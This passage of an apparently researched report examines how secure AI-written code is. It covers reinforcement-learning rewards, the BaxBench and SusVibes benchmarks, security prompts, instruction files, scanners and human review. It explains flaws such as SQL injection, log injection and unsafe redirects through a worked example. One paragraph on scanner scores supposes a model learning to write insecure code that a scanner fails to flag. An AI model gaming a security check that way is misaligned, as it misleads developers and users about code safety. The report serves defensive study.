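Le and colleagues do not report how the untrained models scored on the hidden tests, so the final scores show which reward worked best but not how much each one improved the model. The 11% baseline from Yao and colleagues cannot be used instead, because they judged security with REAL's own analyser. Their trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 60% on that analyser, compared with 39% on the hidden tests in Le and colleagues' version of the experiment. The two teams used different reinforcement learning methods,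 so the choice of security check may not explain the whole gap.

Yao and colleagues also have evidence for static analysis. They got worse results when they trained models with security tests instead of the analyser. At 7 billion parameters, 32% of the test-trained model's answers to the SecCodePLT+ tasks were both working and secure, compared with 62% for the model trained with the analyser. They again used REAL's analyser to measure the security of both models' answers, which gave the model trained with it an advantage. But that model also passed the functional tests more often (76% against 63%), and the way they measured security can't explain that difference.

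Static checks can be a better training signal for functionality than running the code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) reports experiments with DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that refines a whole program over several passes. It scored 67.1% on HumanEval when rewarded with static checks and 53.9% when rewarded by running tests. On MBPP, the advantage of static checks was less than one point. FALCON's lead is therefore evidence for its particular combination of attacks and rules, but does not show that every reward based on running code is better.

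### Smaller gains on whole projects

Coding agents gained much less from FALCON when they worked on full projects. Le and colleagues added it to three agent programs, SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode, and tested them on SusVibes. FALCON attacked the code that an agent had changed and returned any violations for repair, for up to five rounds. The table shows the share of tasks accepted by each kind of test, averaged over the three agent programs:

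| Model | Functional tests | Security tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 44% → 47% | 12% → 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% → 71% | 20% → 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 63% → 64% | 19% → 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82% → 83% | 21% → 25% |

The security gains amount to six to nine tasks out of 186. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had passed the functional tests on 93% of tasks, but FALCON raised its security figure only from 28% to 33%. At least 113 solutions still worked but failed the security tests.

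Larger changes are probably part of the reason. The reference solutions in SusVibes change an average of 172 lines, compared with 10 in CWEval, so attackers have more code to target and a flaw may depend on several files. SusVibes also covers 77 CWE entries, while FALCON's fixed rules cover 33. FALCON relies on its language-model judge to catch other flaws, which it can do only if a probe exposes them.

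### A higher scanner score without safer code

Veracode's security pass rate also depends on a scanner. An AI company could raise the rate by using a similar scanner as a training reward, or by releasing the model version that scores best on such a scanner. Some of the improvement would probably be real, but the model might also learn to write insecure code that the scanner does not flag. It could also pass by leaving out the risky operation, because Veracode does not test whether the code works.

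Developers can overestimate a method's benefits if they measure security and functionality on separate benchmarks, even when they aren't trying to satisfy a scanner. SafeCoder's developers did this and found that their method made the open model CodeLlama write much more secure code with no loss of functionality. When Peng and colleagues tested both properties on the same tasks, they found that the share of working answers fell from 31% to 15% with SafeCoder. The share that both worked and were secure (Func-Sec@1) fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. Among working answers, the secure share barely changed, from 45% to 48%.

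This is only a risk for Veracode's results, because nobody has shown that a commercial model's score rose because its maker optimised it against a scanner.

Tests that run the code also show that newer models have improved. Santos de Moura and colleagues gave CWEval's tasks to 32 models from seven companies. In every model family, the newest generation wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest, although log injection remained a problem for most models.

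Their study includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but no Claude models. Peng and colleagues measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Func-Sec@1 at 46.7%, and Le and colleagues' results by language put Claude Opus 4.8 at about 70%. Some of that increase could come from more answers working. But 60% of Sonnet's working answers were secure, and the share for Opus 4.8 must be at least about 70%, which is what it would be if all its answers worked. The two teams may have used different settings, and Sonnet and Opus are different product lines, but the comparison still suggests that at least part of the rise in Claude's Veracode scores reflects more secure code.

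## Asking the model for secure code

Development teams usually have no say in how AI companies train their models, but they can ask the models for secure code. Veracode recommends security-focused prompting alongside scanning and code review, although the prompts in its own benchmark don't mention security. Other researchers have tested security-focused prompts on larger tasks and checked the results with attacks or security tests. They found that asking for security makes working code safer but can also stop code from working, so the number of programs that both work and are secure often rises only a little.

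### Writing a complete web back end

*BAXBENCH* (2025) describes BaxBench, a benchmark in which a model writes a complete back end, the part of a web application that runs on a server and handles users' requests and data. The benchmark sets 28 scenarios, including a forum and a calculator, in each of 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for building applications), for a total of 392 tasks in six programming languages. For each task, the model receives a specification of the requests the program must accept and the responses it should give.

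The researchers run the finished program in an isolated environment and send it both functional tests and exploits, which are working attacks. In the calculator scenario, a user sends an arithmetic expression as text. The easiest solution in many languages is to run that text as code, which gives the right answer to `2+2` but also lets an attacker run commands on the server. A successful exploit proves that the program has a flaw. The exploits can't cover every flaw, so the benchmark's security rates are upper limits.

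When the request didn't mention security, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a working program in 61% of tasks and a working program that withstood every exploit in 37%. The rates were 56% and 35% for DeepSeek-R1, 62% and 31% for OpenAI's o1, and 45% and 22% for GPT-4o. Across all 11 models, exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs.

A model in Veracode's test can't tell where users' data enters. In BaxBench, the model writes the whole back end, including the code that receives that data, so missing context can't explain most of the flaws there.

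### What a reminder changes

The researchers compared three prompts. One did not mention security, one told the model to follow security best practices, and one listed the specific flaws that the scenario invites and told the model to avoid them. They published exact results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the tasks, both alone and inside OpenHands, a program that turns a model into a coding agent. The last column is calculated from the other two:

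| Set-up | Prompt | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | No reminder | 53.6% | 32.9% | 61% |
| Model alone | General reminder | 45.5% | 34.5% | 76% |
| Model alone | List of flaws | 41.0% | 35.4% | 86% |
| Agent | No reminder | 59.5% | 31.8% | 53% |
| Agent | General reminder | 47.7% | 35.1% | 74% |
| Agent | List of flaws | 45.9% | 39.0% | 85% |

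For every 100 programs the model wrote alone, the general reminder cut the number that worked but were insecure from about 21 to 11. The number that were both working and secure rose by less than two, while the number that didn't work rose by eight. Most of the reduction therefore came from an increase in programs that didn't work.

That can still be a good trade-off for a team that runs functional tests, because the team can easily spot a program that fails and ask for another, while an insecure program that passes may go straight to customers. If the team kept only working programs, 76% of them would be secure with the general reminder, compared with 61% without it. Part of that increase may be a selection effect, though. If the reminder mostly broke programs for harder tasks, and programs for those tasks tend to have more security flaws, a larger share of the remaining programs would be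 secure even if the reminder did nothing to prevent flaws.

With only the general reminder, the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 produced considerably more programs that were both working and secure, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not improve significantly. The reasoning models also lost less functionality. The list of flaws gave every model its highest security rate, but a team can rarely supply such a list because it would have to foresee every flaw before any code exists. The researchers included the list to estimate the most that prompting could achieve.

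Newer models do much better on the original tasks. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) report in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working programs for 81% of BaxBench's tasks, and programs that were also secure for 60%. They left out attacks that try to exhaust server resources because those were often unfair, so the comparison with the 2025 results is only approximate.

The 60% is probably too high. When von Arx and colleagues had AI models write new exploits for the same scenarios, the number of programs marked insecure was more than double the number with the original exploits. They also created 40 new scenarios, on which Sonnet 4.5 produced working code 83% of the time but code that was both working and secure only 36% of the time. On the ten hardest, it produced working, secure code 25% of the time.

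### Adding features to existing projects

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. In SusVibes, the benchmark Le and colleagues used to test FALCON, coding agents add features to real Python projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark for *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a study of vibe coding, in which a person describes a feature to an agent and barely reviews the result.

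Each task comes from a flaw that a human programmer once introduced and somebody later fixed:

1. Zhao and colleagues took the version of the project from just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was insecure.
2. An AI agent deleted the feature and some of the code around it.
3. Another agent wrote a request for the missing feature, without mentioning security.
4. The project's existing tests became the functional tests, and the tests that programmers had added with the fix became the security tests.

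The researchers then ran both sets of tests on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail, the old insecure version had to pass only the functional tests, and the repaired version had to pass everything. Five software experts also checked whether the security tests would reject secure solutions that differed from the original fix, and rewrote tests where necessary. The final set contained 186 tasks, drawn from about 20,000 records of fixed vulnerabilities.

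The agent program SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working solutions to 106 of the 186 tasks, but only 22 of these also passed the security tests. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it wrote 69 working solutions, of which 24 passed. Larger changes were harder to secure. Sonnet 4 produced working, secure solutions for 15% of the tasks whose reference solution changes one file, but for only 3% of those whose reference solution changes more than two.

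The feature requests do not mention security, but Zhao and colleagues added a line telling every agent to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The 22 secure solutions therefore came from an agent that had a general security reminder. Since every agent received it, the results can't show how much it helped.

Agents have since become much better at making features work. The security company Endor Labs runs a public leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, based on SusVibes. In its April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 running in the coding program Cursor scored 84.9% for working solutions and 24.0% for solutions that were also secure. In OpenAI's Codex, it scored 62.6% and 22.4%. Switching programs changed the functional score by about 22 points and the security score by less than two.

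By August, the best security score on the leaderboard was 29.0% (Francis, 2026, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark 2026*). Across the 24 combinations of model and program, the median score was 72.9% for working solutions and 14.8% for secure ones. In September, Endor Labs ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first on both measures. Endor Labs excludes some tasks from the scores and uses them to catch models that reproduce a project's original fix from memory.

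### Telling an agent which flaw to avoid

Zhao and colleagues tried two stronger prompts with SWE-agent and Sonnet 4. In self-selection, the agent read a list of all the CWE types in the benchmark, chose those most relevant to its task, and then wrote the feature with them in mind. In the other method, the researchers simply told the agent which type of flaw the task's security tests targeted. Both prompts kept the general reminder. The table converts the published percentages into tasks:

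| Prompt | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder only | 106 of 186 | 22 | 21% |
| Agent chooses likely flaws | 93 | 27 | 29% |
| Researchers name the flaw | 103 | 28 | 27% |

Zhao and colleagues write in their introduction that these methods reduced functional correctness by seven points, but only self-selection reduced it that much. Naming the flaw resulted in three fewer working solutions, a drop of less than two points. The security gains of five and six tasks are small enough to be due to chance, and they come from one model in one agent program. FALCON achieved gains of similar size on SusVibes with several rounds of attack and repair.

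Even when the agent was told the exact type of flaw, 75 of its 103 working solutions were insecure. It still has to find where that flaw could occur in its own code. The projects average 236,000 lines, so the information it needs may be far from the feature.

In the self-selection results, the agent chose about seven types of flaw per task, although most tasks had only one. Even so, it left out the real flaw in 44% of its working but insecure solutions. In the other 56%, it identified the right type of flaw but still wrote insecure code.

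### Why asking can work

Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, an article about tests the company ran in August 2026, points out that a model can explain parameterised queries and still fail to write one when nobody asks about security. If so, a reminder about security makes the model more likely to use a safe method it has already learned, much as a request for formal English makes certain words more likely.

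BaxBench provides good evidence that models can write more secure code than they do by default. In some scenarios, including the forum, a general security reminder turned mostly insecure results into mostly secure ones. The reminder contains no technical instructions, so the models must already have been able to write those secure programs.

*SecPI* (2026) supports the same explanation with evidence from training. It fine-tuned reasoning models on about 1,300 examples of reasoning about security, and the models then wrote secure code more reliably without any reminder. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the models much new about security. The training probably changed when they used what they already knew.

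### Why asking can fail

Protective code can break a feature. A calculator that doesn't run its input as code has to interpret the arithmetic itself, and the model may get the order of operations wrong. BaxBench found that secure solutions were 5% longer than insecure ones on average, and 15% longer for the calculator. A model might also add restrictions that nobody requested, such as a minimum password length, so its code rejects input that it must accept to pass the functional tests.

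Asking for secure code can make a model's programs less correct, even when the task offers little to protect. With a security instruction, the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of general programming problems, fell by 4.1% and 6.2%, according to *SecPI*. In *CodeAssay* (2026), however, a security prompt caused no significant change in correctness for any of seven models. It did make every model's programs longer and more complex, without consistently reducing the warnings from the scanner Bandit. GPT-4o's warnings fell from 24 to 15, while low-severity warnings for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0 to 20. These counts are a weak measure of security, since longer programs give a scanner more code to flag.

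Other experiments with older models also found modest effects. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that a system prompt asking for secure, production-ready code reduced the average share of vulnerable answers from 64.8% to 60.8% across five models. With 50 tasks in the test, that is an average of two fewer vulnerable answers per model. Results improved a little for authentication and cryptography but hardly changed for memory allocation, even though the prompt warned about integer overflow, an arithmetic error that can make a program reserve too little memory.

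*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Kharma and colleagues with five models and four languages. In that experiment, security prompts changed which types of flaw appeared but did not significantly reduce the total.

### What this means for Veracode's four flaws

SQL injection and weak cryptography are the easiest flaws to prevent with a prompt, because the safe choice does not depend on where the data came from. Explicitly asking for parameterised queries might help most in Java, where models do unusually badly even on these two flaws.

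The main difficulty in preventing cross-site scripting and log injection is knowing which variables are tainted, meaning that they may contain untrusted input. A general reminder to write secure code doesn't identify those variables. Developers can avoid the difficulty with a specific rule that instructs the model to display every variable as plain text and remove line breaks before logging it, though this sometimes garbles text that was already safe.

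In Veracode's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 60% of cross-site scripting tasks without a reminder to write secure code, up from 50% for GPT-5.5. Log injection remained a pronounced weakness. A general reminder may help less there, because the model would first have to identify forged log entries as a danger.

One of the insecure solutions that Zhao and colleagues examined shows how much the wording of a rule matters. The task was to add code that redirects users to another page in Buildbot, a tool for automatically building and testing software. The agent put the new address into the server's response without removing line breaks, so an attacker could add a line to the response and set a cookie in the user's browser. Log injection comes from the same mistake, but a rule that mentioned line breaks only in logs would not have covered this case.

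The other solution was for Wagtail, a system for managing websites, where the agent had to turn an editor's links into HTML. The agent's code accepted any address, including one that begins with `javascript:`, which runs as code when someone clicks the link. An agent could follow a rule to escape special characters and still leave the site open to this kind of cross-site scripting, because the address need not contain any. The project's own fix accepts only addresses that begin in a permitted way.

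Veracode could measure these effects by adding functional tests to its 80 tasks and repeating the tasks with a general security reminder and with specific rules for each flaw.

### Standing instruction files

Developers can put a reminder in an instruction file instead of repeating it in every request. Many coding agents automatically read this file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, from the project's main folder. Teams also use it to describe the project and set rules for changing it.

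The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group that works on the security of freely shared software, published a guide to writing such instructions. In the guide, OpenSSF (2025) advises teams to keep them short, specific and practical. It provides a long sample text, with rules on databases, web pages, passwords, outside software packages and individual programming languages. A team could shorten and adapt it to cover Veracode's four flaws:

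```text
Pass values to database queries as parameters.
Escape user-generated text before putting it into HTML.
Use established libraries and strong algorithms for cryptography.
Remove line breaks from outside data before logging it.
```

The last rule is an addition to OpenSSF's sample, which warns against logging secrets and personal data but has no rule about forged log entries. A team that copied the sample would get no specific protection against the flaw that models handle worst in Veracode's test.

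OpenSSF tells teams to select only the rules that apply to their project, because irrelevant ones can lead the model to write unnecessary or incorrect code against attacks that can't happen. It also suggests asking the model to find problems in its answer and then improve it. It generally advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, since some experiments found that this did not help or made the results worse. OpenSSF says its advice is based on expert opinion and published research. Balter and Wheeler (2025) justify the advice in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* by arguing that vague requests are more likely to produce insecure code.

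An instruction file can also supply facts about the project. A team could write that the comments table contains text from visitors, or name the function that makes such text safe to display. The agent then wouldn't have to trace the data through the whole project.

### Whether instruction files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that instruction files did not significantly improve coding agents' success at ordinary programming tasks. The agents did follow the instructions, so they tested and explored the projects more thoroughly. This suggests that an agent will usually act on a clear security rule, but the experiment did not measure whether doing so makes its code more secure.

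There is still little direct evidence on how rules files affect security. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a researcher gave four agents a 278-word rules file and could not tell whether it affected the flaws in their code. A rules file reaches the model as part of the prompt, so BaxBench and SusVibes are more informative about what one might do. They suggest that a line asking for best practices will leave many flaws in place, and that specific rules may do somewhat better.

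Existing code can influence an agent as well. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol passed every security test when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% when it was insecure. The agents copied patterns from the surrounding code even when nobody told them to follow the existing style. When they were told to follow the project's conventions, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings widened in large C and C++ projects.

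Many teams would put an instruction to match nearby code in a file like AGENTS.md. In a project with old, insecure code, that instruction could work against the security rules in the same file. A team can reduce this risk by naming a secure part of the project for the agent to imitate and stating that the security rules take priority over matching nearby code.

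## Scanning AI-written code before it ships

Security prompts and instruction files leave many flaws in place, so teams also have to check the code after a model has written it. Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal advises treating AI-written code like any other unreviewed code: "scan it, fix it, and never ship it blind." When Veracode announced the 56% figure in July 2026, it made four more specific recommendations:

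- Give developers AI-powered repair tools, such as Veracode Fix, to correct flaws as they work.
- Build security rules into the workflows of coding agents, so that enforcement is automatic.
- Use software composition analysis (SCA), which looks for known vulnerabilities in the outside packages that an application depends on.
- Use Package Firewall to block vulnerable, malicious or non-compliant packages before they reach developers.

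Veracode sells Package Firewall, Fix and a software composition analysis (SCA) service. It names no product for its advice on coding agents, which a team can start following by writing an instruction file.

In an article on the full report, Veracode also advises companies to consider security when they choose a model, verify code while developers write it and again before release, and fix the riskiest flaws first. It recommends rules on which AI coding models staff may use and how they check the output. Veracode sells static and dynamic analysis for verifying code and a product for ranking flaws, but it doesn't sell coding models. Fixing the riskiest flaws first is realistic advice, since Veracode reports that 82% of organisations already have security debt, meaning flaws they have left unfixed.

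Underhill also recommends human review of high-risk code, dynamic testing (which attacks a running application), searches for passwords and access keys left in the code, and limits on what AI tools can access.

### One change on its way to release

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers download their invoices. The agent writes this Python function, in which `make_pdf` comes from an outside package that the shop has not used before:

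```python
@app.get("/invoice")
@login_required
def invoice():
    number = request.args["number"]
    log.info("Invoice requested: " + number)
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
    ).fetchone()
    return make_pdf(row)
```

The first check happens when the agent tries to download the PDF package. A package firewall compares the package with the company's rules and with lists of packages researchers have identified as malicious or vulnerable. Some packages run code during installation, so a check at the end of the pipeline could come too late. Models sometimes invent a plausible package name, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. A list of known malicious packages won't stop one published an hour ago. Allowing only approved packages will, but it also delays legitimate new ones.

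The agent then runs a functional test that logs in as a customer and requests one of that customer's invoices. The test passes. Next, a static analyser traces `number` from the web request to the log and the database command, and reports log injection and SQL injection. The agent receives both findings and rewrites the two statements:

```python
log.info("Invoice requested: " + number.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", ""))
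row = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,)).fetchone()
```

Both repairs are local, so they are good candidates for automation. Lunghi and colleagues found that scanner results helped most when the fix was local, such as replacing one XML parser with another. When a fix required restructuring, the two Qwen models they tested often broke the program.

Specific findings may also help more than general ones. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, examined code that OpenAI's GPT-4o had criticised and revised. The revised code was secure in 64% of cases when the criticism named a particular function or flaw, and in 56% when it gave only broad advice such as "sanitize inputs". The two kinds of criticism were not assigned at random, so the specific criticism may have come from easier tasks.

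After the repair, the pipeline has to rerun both the scanner and the functional tests. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, repair guided by Semgrep cut the share of programs that triggered Semgrep from 74% to 1%. But 52% of the programs raised no alarm and did not work, so a pipeline that checked only for alarms would have accepted them.

SCA then lists all the outside packages in the application, including those the PDF package depends on, and compares each version with a database of published vulnerabilities. It has to run again after release because someone may later discover a flaw in one of those packages. Veracode's single-function tasks don't show how well SCA or a package firewall works.

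Finally, the change must satisfy a rule before it can be merged into the shop's main code. The rule might require that all functional tests pass, that no serious finding is still open, and that no package has a known critical vulnerability. The invoice function now meets all three conditions but still has a serious flaw.

### Flaws that pass every check

Any customer who has logged in can change the invoice number in the address bar and download another customer's invoice. The query should also check who owns the invoice:

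```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

A scanner can't treat every query without an owner check as a flaw, because the same code would be correct for a product catalogue that every customer may browse. Lunghi and colleagues list missing authorisation checks among the flaws that pattern-based rules cannot detect. A language model might guess from the word "invoices" that each invoice is private, but nothing in this function shows whether, for example, a company's accountant should see every invoice its staff have received.

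Somebody who knows the application's design has to state that rule. An automated test can then enforce it by logging in as one customer, requesting another's invoice and expecting a refusal. The table shows what each step can do for this change:

| Step | Can catch | Will probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package firewall | A PDF package already identified as malicious | A malicious package that nobody has reported |
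| Functional tests | A repair that breaks the download | Both injection flaws |
| Static analysis | SQL injection and log injection | The missing owner check |
| SCA | A published vulnerability in the PDF package | An undiscovered one, or unsafe use of a sound package |
| Dynamic testing | SQL injection, and the missing owner check if someone has supplied the rule | Forged log entries, which do not appear in the application's replies |
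| Merge rule | Any serious finding that is still open | Whatever the other steps missed |

Some flaws also extend beyond the code that a scanner examines. Tenable, a security company that tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a tool for finding flaws, describes cases where the vulnerable code is in one service and the attacker's entry point is three services away. Scanning either service alone would not show the connection. Tenable also reports that the model could combine several low-severity findings into one serious attack. Fixing the riskiest flaws first is still sensible, but a merge rule that ignores flaws below a certain severity could let such a combination through.

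Other flaws depend on assumptions about outside code. Vonk found one place where the SparkOne site inserts search results into the page through `innerHTML`. According to a comment there, the search library escapes the text first. The code is safe as long as that is true, but a later version of the library could stop escaping the text. SCA would warn the team only after someone had published the change as a vulnerability.

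### How many flaws conventional scanners find

Firouzi and Ghafari's study gives a direct measurement of scanner accuracy on AI-written code. It covers 1,080 samples from 108 Python tasks, each designed to invite one particular flaw. A trained reviewer checked every sample for that flaw, and a second reviewer, who independently checked one sample per task, agreed closely. They found the flaw in 39% of the samples. The table compares their verdicts with those of two scanners. The "either scanner" row and the last column follow from the published rates:

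| Alarm from | Flaws found | Alarms that were correct | Secure samples flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 32% |
| Both scanners | 30% | 76% | 6% |
| Either scanner | 58% | about 50% | 36% |

A team that acted on every alarm from either scanner would find more than half of the flaws, but about half of the alarms would be false. If it acted only when both scanners agreed, it would get far fewer false alarms but miss 70% of the flaws. GPT-4o had already criticised and revised all of this code, so the remaining flaws may have been harder to spot than those in a first draft.

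Detection rates vary greatly with the kind of flaw. Semgrep and Bandit caught at most 5.6% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, where many of the flaws have no recognisable pattern in the code's text. The rate was 80% to 94% on RiskyPy, which uses tasks chosen to trigger scanners. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 32% of the vulnerable programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote.

The BaxBench alarms did not help identify which of DeepSeek's working programs were insecure. Attacks succeeded against 39% of the working programs with an alarm, compared with 41% of all working programs. The most common alarm concerned a network setting that the tasks require, so a team could improve the result by switching off that rule. On RiskyPy, however, the AI judge that Lunghi and colleagues used rated between 39% and 52% of the working programs with alarms as safe.

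Scanners often raise false alarms on human-written code too. *Memoir* (2026) cites several studies in which false-positive rates on real projects often exceeded 50%, and concludes that no existing scanner combines high coverage with few false alarms. *QASecClaw* (2026) attributes the false alarms to a deliberate choice to report suspicious code rather than risk missing a real flaw. For example, a scanner may report SQL injection because user input appears near a database query, even if the query is parameterised. In the invoice function, such an alarm could remain open after the agent had correctly fixed the code.

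Veracode's scanner may do better. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) says that Veracode claims a false-positive rate of about 1.1% on selected business code, and that a competing scanner from Checkmarx had a rate of 36.3% on the OWASP Benchmark, a standard set of test programs. The two rates are for different code, so they don't show how the scanners compare.

A scanner with a low false-positive rate can also raise many false alarms. The rate usually means the share of safe code that the scanner flags, not the share of alarms that are wrong. Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 places in a program, ten of them flawed. If it finds six of the flaws and flags 1.1% of the 990 safe places, it raises six correct alarms and about 11 false ones. Almost two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong, because flaws are rare in ordinary code. Flaws were common in Firouzi and Ghafari's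 samples, which helped make the scanners' alarms look more reliable than they might be on a real project.

Teams can reduce false alarms by adjusting the scanner's rules. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) describes running CodeQL on 167 versions of Java software with known vulnerabilities, from 110 projects. The researchers reviewed 500 false alarms from the ten rules that produced the most, identified recurring causes and rewrote the rules, which removed 82% of the reviewed alarms. They based the changes on those same alarms, so the reduction would probably be smaller on other projects.

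### Scanners built on language models

AI companies now offer their own scanners, including Anthropic's Claude Code Security, released in February 2026. According to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, conventional scanners compare code with known patterns, while Claude Code Security analyses it with a language model. The product filters out findings it classifies as false alarms, and a person must approve any fix.

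Those features don't establish how many flaws the product finds. Independent comparisons have mostly tested general-purpose models. In *A Methodology for Analysing Coding Bugs for LLMs and SAST* (2025), Tehrani, Buchanan and colleagues gave GPT-4 and two conventional scanners 32 examples of common coding mistakes. GPT-4 found 30, and the two scanners together found 11. The test was small, and because every example contained a mistake, it could not measure how often GPT-4 flags safe code.

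Conventional scanners still seem to be better at limiting false alarms. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) found this advantage when it compared language models with SonarQube, CodeQL and SnykCode, although the models rivalled the scanners in the number of flaws they found. Both studies used models that are now old, so current models may do considerably better on both measures.

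The model that scans the code may also have the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a function that was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on one trusted site. An attacker could get past its check with an address that began with the trusted site's name, followed by an @ sign and another site's name. GPT-4o frequently offered this code as secure, and neither CodeQL nor Semgrep flagged it. GPT-4o found and fixed the problem only after the researchers mentioned the risk of unsafe redirects.

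SRLabs, a German security consultancy, warns that using AI security tools on AI-written code becomes self-referential if a team treats the tools' findings as decisions. In the invoice pipeline, this could happen if one model wrote the function, judged the alarms and approved its own repair. Scanning with a different model might help, but a conventional scanner and tests with real attacks provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

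SRLabs also points to the burden of checking poor reports. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. They said they wanted fewer low-quality reports and less work validating them.

### A better model or a scanner

In October 2026, Veracode claimed that a mid-range model with its scanner beats a top model whose code nobody verifies. Vonk, who reported the claim, thinks it may be true but calls the report partly a sales argument. Suppose the mid-range model writes flawed code in 50% of tasks, the scanner finds 60% of the flaws, and the team fixes every flaw it finds. The share of flawed code that remains is

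0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.20

The best models in that round passed 73% of the tasks, so without a scanner they would leave 27% flawed. On these assumptions Veracode is right. If the scanner finds a share d of the flaws, the claim holds as long as

0.50 × (1 − d) < 0.27, or d > 0.46

The measured detection rates fall on both sides of 46%:

| Scanner and code | Flaws found | Flawed code left by the mid-range model |
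| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep and Bandit, SecEvalPlus | at most 5.6% | at least 47% |
| Semgrep, BaxBench (DeepSeek) | 32% | 34% |
| CodeQL, GPT-4o samples | 34% | 33% |
| Semgrep, GPT-4o samples | 54% | 23% |
| CodeQL or Semgrep, GPT-4o samples | 58% | 21% |
| Semgrep and Bandit, RiskyPy | 80% to 94% | 3% to 10% |
| No scanner, top model | – | 27% |

It is optimistic to assume that the team fixes every detected flaw. With a detection rate of 60%, the team must successfully fix at least 77% of the flaws it detects for the claim to hold, because 0.46 / 0.60 is about 0.77.

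RiskyPy gives a rough idea of how far repair falls short. The scanners flagged 94% of DeepSeek's insecure programs, so perfect repair would have removed nearly all the flaws. With one of Lunghi and colleagues' two methods, the insecure share of working programs fell only from 45% to 22%. That reduction of about 52% is slightly more than the claim requires, but the tasks were chosen to suit scanners. Fewer programs worked after repair, so part of the reduction may come from repairs that broke insecure programs.

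The comparison also depends on the assumed 50% failure rate. That rate was about right for an ordinary model in July 2026, but Veracode reported an average pass rate of 62% in October. A model with that score fails 38% of the tasks, so a scanner would need to find only 29% of its flaws for it to match the unscanned top model. CodeQL's 34% detection rate on the GPT-4o samples would be just enough.

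However, an average detection rate may not apply to the flaws a particular model leaves. A model that passes half of Veracode's tasks probably fails mostly on cross-site scripting and log injection, so a scanner good at finding weak cryptography would help little.

Veracode's benchmark can't supply the missing detection rate, because Veracode uses its own scanner to decide which tasks a model fails. A team that scanned the same code with the same tool would, by definition, detect 100% of the recorded flaws. If the team then repaired every one correctly, even a model that had failed every task would end up with no recorded flaws and beat the top model. Any flaw the scanner missed would count as a pass both before and after the repair.

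Those missed flaws also mean the real failure rates could be higher than the published ones. Suppose the scanner raises no false alarms and finds 60% of each model's flaws. A published failure rate of 50% would then mean a real rate of 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%, and 27% would mean 45%. Scanning and repair would lower the mid-range model's rate from 83% to 33%, which is still better than 45% but far from safe.

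The threshold stays at 46% in this example because both real rates are higher by the same factor. It would change if the scanner found a smaller share of one model's flaws than of the other's. A fair comparison would test both models' final code with another method, such as BaxBench's attacks.

The comparison also leaves out the option of scanning the top model's code. A scanner that detects 60% of flaws would leave about 11% of that code flawed (0.27 × 0.40), roughly half as much as with the mid-range model and the same scanner. Veracode argues that a model that writes fewer flaws creates less repair work. The main reason to prefer the mid-range model is price. AI companies usually charge per token processed, so a team that generates a lot of code may save more with a cheaper model than it spends on a scanner. SnykCode, for example, cost $25 a month per developer in 2025.

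## Human review of AI-written code

Only someone who knew the shop could tell that its invoice function needed an owner check. That is a strong reason to have a person read each change before a team merges it, and to make that person responsible for the change. This is difficult because coding agents can write changes faster than anyone can read them.

### AI's share of committed code

Veracode argues from the volume of AI-written code, claiming that AI "now authors roughly half of all committed code" in organisations that use AI coding tools. Its article on the summer report gives no source for the figure and does not define AI-written code, so a line that a model suggested and a programmer then rewrote might or might not count. Veracode's press release omits the restriction to organisations that use the tools, making the figure a much broader claim about all software.

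Sonar, which sells the code-checking tool SonarQube, found a similar number in a survey. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers 1,149 developers surveyed online in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar asked what percentage of the code they committed was "generated or significantly assisted by AI tools". The 979 who answered estimated an average of 42% for 2025 and expected 55% in 2026.

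Veracode's "roughly half" would fit between those two numbers, but Veracode doesn't cite Sonar's survey. Sonar's figure is an average of personal estimates and includes code that people wrote with a lot of AI help. The figure makes Veracode's claim plausible for developers who already use AI, but it can't show that models write half of the code on their own.

### How many developers check the code

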